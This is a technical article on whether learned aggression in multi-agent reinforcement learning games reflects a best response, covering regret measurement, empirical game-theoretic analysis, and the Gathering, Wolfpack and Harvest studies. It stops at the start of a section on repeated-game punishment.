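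In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule "uncoupled" if the way a player adjusts may depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule of the smooth, memoryless kind they study is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one.

One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the others at 0.5. A rule that leads to equilibrium must keep player 1 at 0.51 in the altered game. But player 1's payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also keep it at 0.51 in the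 original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same argument applies to each player, so the rule doesn't directly correct any player's deviation from 0.5, and it follows mathematically that some small deviations grow.

The cycles that Goll and colleagues found came from the particular algorithm they used, and the theorem does not explain them. Hart and Mas-Colell note that suitable uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in some families of games, including those that players can solve by discarding actions that are never best. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is one of these games.

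Later work narrowed the result. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that learning rules with extra internal variables can reach the equilibrium even in the 2003 counterexample. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that a more recent impossibility theorem covers every possible rule but depends on degenerate games. It says the real obstacle is likely to be the amount of computation needed to find an equilibrium. So a claim that agents fight because they reached an equilibrium needs evidence that they reached one.

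### Beliefs that nobody tests

Agents can also settle into a stable fight that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have been attacking each other for some time. Each believes that the other attacks unconditionally. This belief fits every round they have seen, and if it were true, attacking would be the best response.

But this belief is false. If one agent kept the peace, it would get 0 instead of 1 in that round, but its partner would copy it in the next, and both could then get 3 in every later round. With a discount factor above 1/3, the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Neither agent learns this because neither tries keeping the peace.

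Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, which are correct about on-path situations, those that arise when everyone plays as usual. The beliefs may be wrong about off-path situations, which arise only after someone deviates. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but the fight between the two tit-for-tat players is self-confirming without being a Nash equilibrium. Peace can also depend on untested beliefs, if each agent expects retaliation that would never come.

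Agents usually test such beliefs by exploring, but one peaceful move may not be enough. The agent that makes it immediately loses a point, and if it goes back to attacking in the next round, it will attack just as its partner responds with its own first peaceful move.

### Does selection belong to the game?

The game determines which equilibria exist and, to some extent, how easily learners reach each one. Raising P from 1 to 2 in the stag hunt makes peace harder to reach for any agent that responds to its estimate of q. But that estimate isn't part of the game, and neither are the exploration rate or the values 3 and 2 in the Q-learner's table. So if learning selected the fight, something about the agents or their training made a difference.

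Learning settings such as the exploration rate need not amount to a trait of aggression. If two stag hunt players have an exploration rate of 0.7, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy, each keeps the peace in between 35% and 65% of rounds, whatever it is trying to do. If P is 2, peace is the better choice only against a partner that is peaceful more than two-thirds of the time, so both agents learn to attack. If P is 0.5, the threshold is one-third, and both learn to keep the peace. The same exploration rate therefore leads to a fight under one set of payoffs and peace under another, whereas a taste for harm would favour attack under both.

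Owners can also choose their learning algorithms' settings strategically. In Conjeaud's model, two owners choose the exploration rates of their algorithms, which then play a social dilemma such as setting prices. He proves that in every equilibrium of the owners' game, both owners earn more than they would if the algorithms played the one-round equilibrium. But in his simulations, the owners tend to choose more exploration than is jointly best, because each gains when its algorithm is quicker to exploit the other.

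## How is a learned policy tested for being a best response?

To find out whether an agent's attacks are a best response, researchers hold the other agents' policies fixed and look for a policy that would have earned the agent more. The most it could have gained is its regret. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's policies, and uᵢ for agent i's average payoff. Then

Regretᵢ = max over π′ of uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

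The maximum covers every policy the agent could have used, including its present one, so regret is never negative. It is zero when the present policy is a best response. Adding up the regrets gives one number for the whole group:

NashConv = Regret₁ + Regret₂ + … + Regretₙ.

This sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, interpret it as a distance from equilibrium. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, use the largest individual regret instead. If no player can gain more than ε by switching policies, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

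Regret is easy to calculate from a payoff table with two actions. In the apple game, though, a policy assigns an action to every possible view of the grid, and there are too many such policies to list. There is also no payoff table, only a simulator that produces scores. Empirical game-theoretic analysis therefore uses a handful of policies. Researchers play them against one another in simulation, enter the average scores in a table, and analyse the table as a game, called the empirical game. The method developed around auctions and trading competitions, and Wellman and colleagues report that it helped explain why software traders in a 2003 supply-chain tournament were prone to ruinous price cutting.

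### An example with three policies

Suppose a researcher has two policies for a two-player game, a peaceful one that never attacks and an aggressive one that always does. She later adds a retaliator, which attacks only after its partner has attacked. The invented numbers below are average scores for the policy on the left.

| | Against peaceful | Against aggressive | Against retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
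| **Peaceful** | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| **Aggressive** | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| **Retaliator** | 10 | 4 | 10 |

With only the first two policies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The aggressive policy scores 4 more against a peaceful partner and 3 more against an aggressive one, so mutual aggression is the only equilibrium. The researcher might conclude that the game forces agents to be aggressive.

This conclusion held only because the policy set left out the retaliator. Against a retaliator, attacking earns 6 and retaliating earns 10, so two retaliators are also in equilibrium. Mutual aggression remains an equilibrium because, against an aggressive partner, a retaliator earns 4 and an attacker earns 5. The choice between aggression and retaliation is therefore a stag hunt, and retaliating has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the partner is a retaliator is above one in five.

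The regrets for each pairing are:

| Pairing | First agent's regret | Second agent's regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful and peaceful** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Peaceful and aggressive** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Peaceful and retaliator** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Aggressive and aggressive** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Aggressive and retaliator** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Retaliator and retaliator** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a peaceful agent is paired with a retaliator, nobody attacks and both score 10, just as with two retaliators. But only the two retaliators are in equilibrium, since an agent facing the peaceful policy could get 14 by attacking. Some peaceful agents can survive in a population of retaliators. If a share r of possible partners are retaliators and the rest are peaceful, an attacker averages 14 − 8r, which is no better than 10 as long as at least half are retaliators.

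Checking whether one line-up is an equilibrium takes much less simulation than filling in the whole payoff table. Ten players choosing among ten policies can form 92,378 different line-ups, even if all that matters is how many players use each policy. To check whether all ten players using the aggressive policy is an equilibrium, a researcher needs to simulate only that line-up and the nine in which one player switches to another policy.

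### Training new policies to add to the table

In the example, the researcher had to think of the retaliator herself. Lanctot and colleagues automated the search with a procedure called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with a small set of policies, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and fill in the payoff table.
3. Solve the table, which gives each policy a probability.
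4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against partners drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

Once the partners' policies are fixed, they are part of the environment, so any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can train the new policy in step 4. If the new policy outscores the existing ones against the same partners, the difference in score estimates regret. A researcher can stop when the gains become negligible.

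There are several ways to solve the table in step 3. Solving for a Nash equilibrium gives an older method called double oracle. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, although it may have to add every policy first. Training against only the latest policy gives iterated best response, and weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play.

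A search can find one equilibrium and miss others. Suppose double oracle starts with the peaceful policy in the example. The best response is the aggressive policy, so double oracle adds it to the table, and mutual aggression becomes the equilibrium. The best response to an aggressive partner is again the aggressive policy, so the search stops without adding the retaliator.

The aggressive policy outscores the retaliator against both peaceful and aggressive partners, and therefore against any mixture of them, so training against a different mixture would not help. Retaliation becomes the better choice only when some partners retaliate too. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responding to equilibrium policies can overfit to one equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. To counter this, they give every policy in the table a minimum probability,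 but this can't help if no policy in the table retaliates.

A researcher looking for a peaceful equilibrium could add a retaliatory policy by hand, or add policies from separate training runs in case some learned to retaliate. She could also train new policies for something besides their own score. Wellman and colleagues report that this can steer the search towards equilibria with desired qualities.

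Pairing a policy with partners from separate runs can also show whether it is a good response only to its training partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents in laser tag, where an agent earns a point by hitting another twice with a beam, and then swapped partners between runs that differed only in their random seed. On one small map, a pair's average reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%. A parallel version of the response-oracle procedure, which trains against a range of partners, cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. Low regret measured only against the training partner may therefore reflect a convention specific to that pair.

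### What happens when a policy is missing

Regret calculated from an empirical game compares a policy only with the other policies in the table. For a given pair of agents, adding policies can raise the calculated regret but can't lower it. Apart from sampling error, a positive regret therefore stays positive, but a regret of zero may become positive when more policies are added.

A missing policy can also make a fight look like an equilibrium when it isn't. Suppose further training finds a policy that dodges attacks and scores 7 against the aggressive policy. Each agent in the aggressive pair would then have a regret of 2, so mutual aggression would not be an equilibrium.

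Enlarging the table doesn't always bring its solution closer to an equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four policies, where the scores shown are for the policy on the left:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Policy 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Policy 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Policy 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

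If a researcher adds the policies to the table in numerical order, the table always has an equilibrium in which both players use the newest policy. Each of these equilibria has zero regret among the policies available at the time, but their regrets in the full game are 3, 4, 5 and finally 0, so the solution gets worse until the researcher adds policy 4.

Wellman and colleagues acknowledge few strong theoretical links between the equilibria of a restricted table and those of the full game. Confidence generally depends on experimental evidence, such as repeated searches that fail to find a better policy.

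### How accurate are the averages?

Simulated scores vary from match to match, so the averages in the table contain errors. In the three-policy example, mutual aggression is an equilibrium because 5 is greater than 4, but if each average could be wrong by more than 0.5, the estimates might come out in the opposite order.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove bounds on how much such errors can affect the equilibria. If every average payoff is within ε of its true value, the estimated regret is off by at most 2ε, because regret is a difference between two payoffs. Every true equilibrium then has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and any combination of policies with an estimated regret of at most 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. With ε = 0.5, a researcher who keeps every combination with an estimated regret of 1 or less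 will not miss any equilibrium among those policies. Some of the combinations she keeps may not be equilibria, but none will have a true regret above 2.

The guarantee requires all the averages to be accurate at once, and a larger table gives more chances for at least one to be badly wrong. Wellman and colleagues give a sufficient number of matches per pairing, based on a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

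m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Here c is the range of possible scores in a single match, K is the number of averages, and δ is the acceptable probability that any of them is wrong by more than ε. If scores range from 0 to 20, a table with nine averages needs about 4,700 matches per pairing for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Halving ε quadruples this to about 18,800. With thirty policies instead of three, each pairing needs only about 8,400 matches at ε = 0.5, but the number of pairings rises from 6 to 465.

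These guarantees are often very conservative. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction with 20 samples for each entry in the table. A related formula guaranteed only that the averages were within about 5.63 of their true values, but the equilibrium the researchers calculated had a true regret of 0.01. They also estimated the error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the recorded scores and recalculating the regret each time. In 50 repetitions, the average regret was 0.24, and the regret at the 95% confidence level was 0.72.

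Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can be too optimistic if the scores are skewed or include outliers. This could matter in games where fights are rare but greatly reduce scores, because a small sample might contain no fights.

### Exact and trained best responses

In a small game, a researcher can calculate the best response exactly by dynamic programming. With the partner's policy fixed, let V(s) be the highest long-run payoff an agent can get from situation s. It satisfies

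V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]},

where a is an action, r is the immediate payoff, s′ is the next situation and E is an average over chance events.

The two tit-for-tat agents described earlier keep attacking each other. With the same payoffs and γ = 0.9, each agent gets 1 per round, so continuing the fight is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If one agent knew that its partner used tit-for-tat, it could cooperate from now on. It would get 0 in the next round and 3 in every round after that, for a total of 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 27. The equation shows that no policy does better, so each agent has a regret of 17.

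If γ were below 1/3, ending the fight would not increase the agent's discounted return, and regret would be zero. A researcher testing whether learning produced a best response should therefore use the discount factor and rewards the agent was trained on.

Exact calculation is infeasible in large games, such as one version of poker with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The alternative is to train a new agent against the fixed policy and see how much more it earns. This gives only a lower bound on regret, because training may have missed a better policy.

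*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this method misses in two-player zero-sum games where the exact answer was known. In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, a neural network found about 86% of the possible gain against players that acted at random. In a much larger poker game, the network found 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always called. A hand-designed search method for poker found only 65% against the random player but 99% against the one that always called. A researcher can therefore run several searches and use the largest gain found, which is still a lower bound on the possible gain.

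A search for an opponent that beats a policy may fail because of limits in the search, even when the policy can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and then trained opponents against versions of it from different stages of training. The opponents learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 or more. The researchers believe these opponents failed because they never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

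Training is also much slower than exact calculation. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and training took 150 seconds. Researchers therefore have little reason to use training where exact calculation is possible, as in some simple pricing simulations.

### What a pass and a fail show

If an aggressive agent has low regret, no policy that the researcher found would have given it a much higher payoff against the same partners. The best-response explanation predicts this, but the low regret could also come from a trait that happens to bring high payoffs. In the three-policy example, an agent that attacks an aggressive partner has zero regret whether it would attack under any payoffs or attacks only because it learned that attacking gives it a higher payoff.

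High regret counts against the best-response explanation. An agent that keeps attacking retaliators scores 6 when it could score 10, so its attacks can't be a best response to those partners. A researcher would still have to rule out other causes before attributing the attacks to a stable tendency. The agent's training may have stopped too early, its estimates may be out of date, or it may have learned with different partners.

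Regret also includes mistakes that have nothing to do with aggression. An agent in the apple game could attack at the right moments but still have high regret because it is bad at collecting apples. A more direct test of whether the attacks help would be to disable the agent's beam and leave the rest of its policy unchanged. The attacks were hurting its score if the score rises without them, and helping if it falls, even if the policy as a whole is not a best response.

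Whether a regret is high depends on the size of the payoffs. A regret of 1 is substantial if the agents score about 5, as in the example, but negligible if they score 1,000. A high regret should also be clearly larger than the sampling error.

### Uses on language models

Researchers have recently applied parts of this method to language models, mostly to answer different questions. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a randomly generated zero-sum payoff table and asks it to propose policies for both players. The score depends on how much either player could gain by switching policies. This measures whether a model can solve a game from its payoff table, but a model that can may still behave differently when it is one of the players. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) instead uses language models to generate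 policies for multi-agent games.

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds an empirical game in which each player's policy is a choice of one of 13 language models. The payoffs come from an existing collection of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games between the models. Regret in this game is what a player could gain by switching to another of the 13 models, so it does not measure what the same model could gain by negotiating differently.

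*Game of Phones* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior in a conflict. Language models simulate conversations between a phone scammer and a baiter, who strings the scammer along. For each pair of strategies, the study averages the scammer's payoff over the turns when the two sides used that pair. It then calculates a Nash equilibrium and compares it with how often the models used each strategy. A close match would suggest that the models had found effective strategies during the conversations.

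But such a match would be weaker evidence than low regret in a controlled simulation. The models chose their strategies as the conversations developed, so a strategy's average payoff partly reflects when they used it. If scammers mostly made threats after the other side had started to give in, threats would look more effective than they are. Averaging payoffs turn by turn can also undervalue a strategy whose benefits come only later in the call. To measure regret more directly, a researcher could assign strategies at random, or hold one side's policy fixed and compare the total payoffs of different policies over whole calls.

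## Was the aggression in the Gathering and Wolfpack games a best response?

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues published a study of two games, an apple game called Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack. The study began a line of research on what they named sequential social dilemmas, in which keeping the peace or attacking takes a series of actions rather than one choice. They found that attacking earned more than peaceful play in many versions of Gathering, but they did not establish that the attacks were best responses, because they compared only two kinds of policy and did not search for a better one.

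### Rules and results

An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent can move one square in any direction, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. The researchers varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent (one that has been hit twice) stays off the grid.

Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, while the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1. The measure of aggression was the number of shots agents fired, including misses, divided by the time that both were on the grid. With eight actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, random choices alone produce a shot about once every 80 steps.

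Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagged rivals stayed away longer. These differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of fire changed with further training, it almost always rose.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose apples are so scarce that each of two agents collects 0.05 per step. An agent that spends five steps aiming gives up at most 0.25 apples. If its rival then stays away for 25 steps, the agent gains the rival's share, 1.25 apples. If the rival stays away for only five steps, the agent gains 0.25 apples and the attack breaks even. Now suppose apples are so plentiful that each agent picks one every two steps whether or not the other is there. An agent that spends five steps aiming then gives up 2.5 apples and gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that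 agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them.

The best-response explanation predicts these results. But the researchers trained new agents for each setting, so the results show that the payoffs affect what agents learn. They don't show whether agents that learned to shoot under scarcity would keep shooting after it ended.

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of lone hunting was two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the qualifying distance was greater. When they cooperated, either they met before hunting or one found the prey and waited for the other. Neither wolf can injure its partner, so lone hunting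 is aggressive only in that it leaves the partner without a share.

### What the payoff tables compare

To find out which dilemma each version of Gathering resembled, the researchers reduced it to a table with two choices:

1. They took peaceful policies from agents that had trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents that had trained with scarce apples and long removals.
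2. They drew policies from the two groups, matched them for an episode and entered the scores in the table.
3. They repeated this until the averages settled, which gave estimates of R, S, T and P.
4. They did the same for each combination of apple and removal times.

Some combinations produced no social dilemma, and most of the rest produced prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive agents usually take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. In Wolfpack, policies chosen in a similar way produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the settings.

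In a table that is a prisoner's dilemma, aggression is the best response to both policies, but the table contains only those two. An agent that fires only after its rival has fired might do better, as the retaliator did in the three-policy example, and so might an agent that is good at dodging. The definition of a sequential social dilemma also leaves out moderately aggressive policies, because it counts a policy as peaceful below one threshold and aggressive above a higher one. A game qualifies if some pair of policies, one from each group, produces the right order of payoffs. The game is then a dilemma between those two policies, but the definition does not identify the equilibria of the full game.

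The policies may also differ in more than aggression, because they were trained under different conditions. Agents that trained with scarce apples may have learned to wait where an apple was about to appear, while agents with plentiful apples had less need to. If so, the first group would score higher on a sparse grid even with their beams switched off. Part of the apparent advantage of aggression could therefore come from being better at collecting apples. The policies came from the two ends of the range, so the tables for the settings in between include none of the agents that learned there. Leibo and colleagues did not measure how much those agents could have gained by changing their policies.

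The researchers could also have used these matches, which moved agents from sparse grids to plentiful ones, to test whether shooting had become a habit. Instead, they used them to estimate payoffs and did not compare how often the relocated agents fired.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents and left the rules alone:

| Change to the agents | Shooting in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
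|---|---|---|
| **Higher discount factor** | More | More |
| **More stored experience** | Less | Less |
| **Larger neural network** | More | Less |

Tagging takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it is more attractive to a patient agent, meaning one with a higher discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 78% of an apple now, while with 0.9 it is worth only 7%. Two agents with different discount factors can therefore have different best responses to the same rival. This explanation applies to Gathering, and the researchers offer none for the effect of patience in Wolfpack.

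An agent's stored experience is the batch of recent steps it learns from, normally 100,000 steps but a million in one comparison. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering, a larger batch helps agents learn to avoid the beam more than it helps them learn to aim it. In Wolfpack, a larger batch gives agents more chances to learn to hunt together.

The effect of network size is the hardest result to reconcile with a table of payoffs. Both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma, yet larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that a larger network makes difficult behavior easier to learn, and that the difficult behavior is aggression in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it must track the rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, an agent can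 chase the prey alone, but it must track its partner to hunt jointly.

If this is right, network size does not act like a general tendency toward aggression, which should push behavior in the same direction in both games. It also means that when small networks in Gathering played peacefully even though attacking would have earned more reward, they did so because they had not learned to aim. Their restraint was therefore not due to a peaceful disposition, and it was not a peaceful equilibrium either, because their policies were not best responses.

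The researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they did not vary difficulty directly. If it is right, a wider beam should narrow the gap between small and large networks in Gathering, because aiming would be easier. Patience and memory each had effects in the same direction in both games, as expected of a trait, but two games are too few to show a general tendency.

### Tagging in a shared orchard

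Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put more agents into an orchard that they could deplete. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with more than four nearby and 1% with one or two. With none, the apple does not return until the next episode. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps but does not directly change the shooter's or the target's score.

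Training went through three phases. At first, the agents wandered, collected plenty of apples and learned not to use the beam, which brought them no benefit. After about 900 episodes, they picked so efficiently that they stripped the orchard early in each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they began tagging each other to get at the last apples. Tagging spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When the researchers disabled tagging, harvesting was much less sustainable, and agents frequently used up the apples before the episode ended.

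Tagging lowers the victim's payoff at the time, so it is aggression in the sense used here, but it also protected the apples that all the agents depended on. *Gossip Agents* (2026) similarly attributes sustainability in this game, which later researchers call Harvest, to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

This history is better evidence for a game-based explanation than a comparison between separately trained agents, because the same learners stopped using the beam when it brought no benefit and began using it once apples had become scarce. However, agents that started tagging when apples were very scarce kept tagging as apples became more abundant. This could be a habit that outlasted the conditions that produced it, or it could be a good response, since removing a rival early preserves the patch for later.

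Perolat and colleagues also let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent kept the others out of a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. All twelve learned on the same map, so this comparison avoids a weakness of the Gathering tables.

To examine larger numbers of taggers, the researchers drew a Schelling diagram, which plots the payoff of each choice against how many others make it. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the others chose. If those are the only two choices, everyone tagging is the equilibrium. The average payoff was highest with seven non-taggers, so the group did worse at the equilibrium than it could have. Like the Gathering tables, the diagram omits policies that use the beam selectively, such as one that tags only agents about to take the last apple in a patch.

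Walls could turn small differences in when agents learned into large differences in reward. On maps with enclosed areas that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. When the areas were equally productive, its lead eventually disappeared. When one area was richer, the others never caught up. All the agents had started with the same abilities, and the leader had learned first, but someone who saw only the finished agents might conclude that it was more aggressive by nature.

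### New partners, new payoffs and missing policies

Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios, measures how well trained agents do with partners they did not train with. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) keep the physical game the same and replace some of the players with a separately trained population. The agents under test can be the majority or the minority, and they cannot learn during the test. In another kind of scenario, every player runs a copy of one policy, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

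This is close to what a test for a trait needs. If an agent kept tagging among partners where tagging lowered its score, habit would become a more plausible explanation. But the main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test, and a low score could come from needless attacks, poor defence or bad harvesting. The score also doesn't measure regret, because it isn't compared with what the best available policy would earn. Agents that learned to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents that learned to maximise their own, which is a reason not to treat training on group reward as a remedy.

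*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented many of these games and drew Schelling diagrams for nine of them. The cooperators had trained on a reward shared by the whole group, and the defectors on individual rewards. The diagrams for three versions of Harvest showed what is called fear, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some others defected, although it did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. If agents choose only between these two policies, Harvest therefore resembles a stag hunt, and restraint can be an equilibrium. Defection here mostly means taking too many apples, so the result does not contradict the finding that tagging increases an agent's reward.

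Agents with individual rewards nevertheless ended up far from the cooperative outcome. Guo and colleagues varied how much another agent's apple was worth compared with the learner's own:

| Value of another agent's apple | Return in open Harvest | Return in Harvest with rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 67 | 71 |
| **0.25** | 70 | 191 |
| **0.5** | 283 | 311 |
| **0.75** | 393 | 323 |
| **1** | 420 | 338 |

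The learning algorithm stayed the same, so the payoffs made the difference. Low levels of reward sharing also had more effect when walls divided the orchard into rooms. Agents in that version can zap intruders, but with individual rewards their return was still only 71. The recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw once agents learned to tag may therefore depend on details such as the map, the learning algorithm and what happens to an agent after a hit. In SocialJax, an agent that is hit reappears elsewhere on the map or at a starting point, depending on the implementation, instead of always being removed for 25 steps as in the 2017 game.

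Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) made the most direct search for better policies in a game of this kind, in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*. They applied policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly trains new policies against existing ones, to the orchard game with a tagging beam. (They call it Gathering, a name that Lanctot and colleagues had already given to an apple game with no tagging.) They measured regret against policies from separate runs as well as those found in the same search. One of their new methods reached about 30% less regret than the standard procedure with a quarter of the simulation, and another nearly solved a two-player version. So search can find low-regret policies in a game with a tagging beam. Smith and colleagues were comparing search methods, however, and did not measure whether the low-regret policies were peaceful or violent.

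Smith and colleagues also found a conflict caused by a flaw in the rules. In the software they started from, two agents could remove each other in the same step. Agents learned to do this repeatedly, so neither collected anything, whereas taking turns in the original Gathering gave each attacker some time alone. The pattern may still have been hard to escape, since an agent that held its fire would probably be hit anyway. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the rule, without changing the agents' rewards.

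More recent work uses language models in these games. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tells each of five agents in a Harvest game that only its own points count and that a zap changes nobody's points. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) instead asked language models to write a program that all ten agents in a larger version of Gathering would run, then revise it over three rounds. Some models saw only the average reward per agent, while others also saw measures of equality, sustainability and peace. Both groups were told to maximise the reward.

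In Gallego's printed examples, the program written from reward alone divided the grid into strips but also chased wounded opponents and fired at close targets. The program written with the extra measures assigned territory by distance and never fired. The total harvest was almost the same under both kinds of feedback, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3.47 and 3.53 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

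The combat code is probably not a best response. Every agent ran the same program, so none could gain a lasting advantage, and Gallego describes the fighting as a waste of actions. The prompt may have encouraged the fighting by supplying functions for listing opponents and finding targets. But the program that never fires has not been shown to be an equilibrium either. Testing that would require letting one of the ten agents run different code, since a lone attacker might collect more apples than its peaceful neighbours.

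## How can the threat of retaliation keep the peace?

When the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) is repeated, agents can keep the peace if an attacker would later lose more than it gains immediately. Economists worked out when this happens, largely by studying firms that keep prices high without a binding contract. They use "punishment" for a response that makes a departure from expected play unprofitable. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too.

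The simplest example is grim trigger, under which one attack by either agent makes both attack in every later round. An agent that always keeps the peace gets R per round, which is worth R/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that attacks now gets T once and P in every round after that. Peace is at least as good if

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ),

which rearranges to

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this gives the threshold of 1/3 mentioned earlier. A stronger temptation raises the threshold, to 1/2 if T were 5. A milder punishment also raises it, again to 1/2 if P were 2 and T stayed at 4.

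The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. If that chance is 1/2 after every round, the game lasts only two rounds on average, but peace can still be an equilibrium.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) extended the idea to other games. The players threaten to switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game if anyone departs from the expected play. This threat can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to that equilibrium, provided they are patient enough.

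### Threats worth carrying out

A threat to retaliate may deter an attack even if nobody would want to carry out the threat. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium to exclude such threats. He named it "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). In this kind of equilibrium, the agents' policies must be best responses to each other in every situation the game could reach, including those that never arise when the agents follow these policies.

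Grim trigger passes this test because, once both agents are attacking in every round, an agent that kept the peace would get 0 instead of 1, and its partner would keep attacking anyway.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is generally not a credible threat. Suppose A attacks once by accident and both agents then follow tit-for-tat. They take turns attacking, starting with B. B's payoffs from its first retaliation onwards are 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − γ²). If B ignored the attack, it would get 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ). Retaliating is better only if γ is below 1/3, but tit-for-tat deters attacks only if γ is at least 1/3. So agents patient enough to be deterred would rather forgive an attack than retaliate.

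Two tit-for-tat agents that start peacefully are in a Nash equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3, because neither gains by attacking first. The Q-learners' equilibria described earlier did not include tit-for-tat because each policy had to be a best response in every situation the learners could remember.

### Punishing agents that refuse to punish

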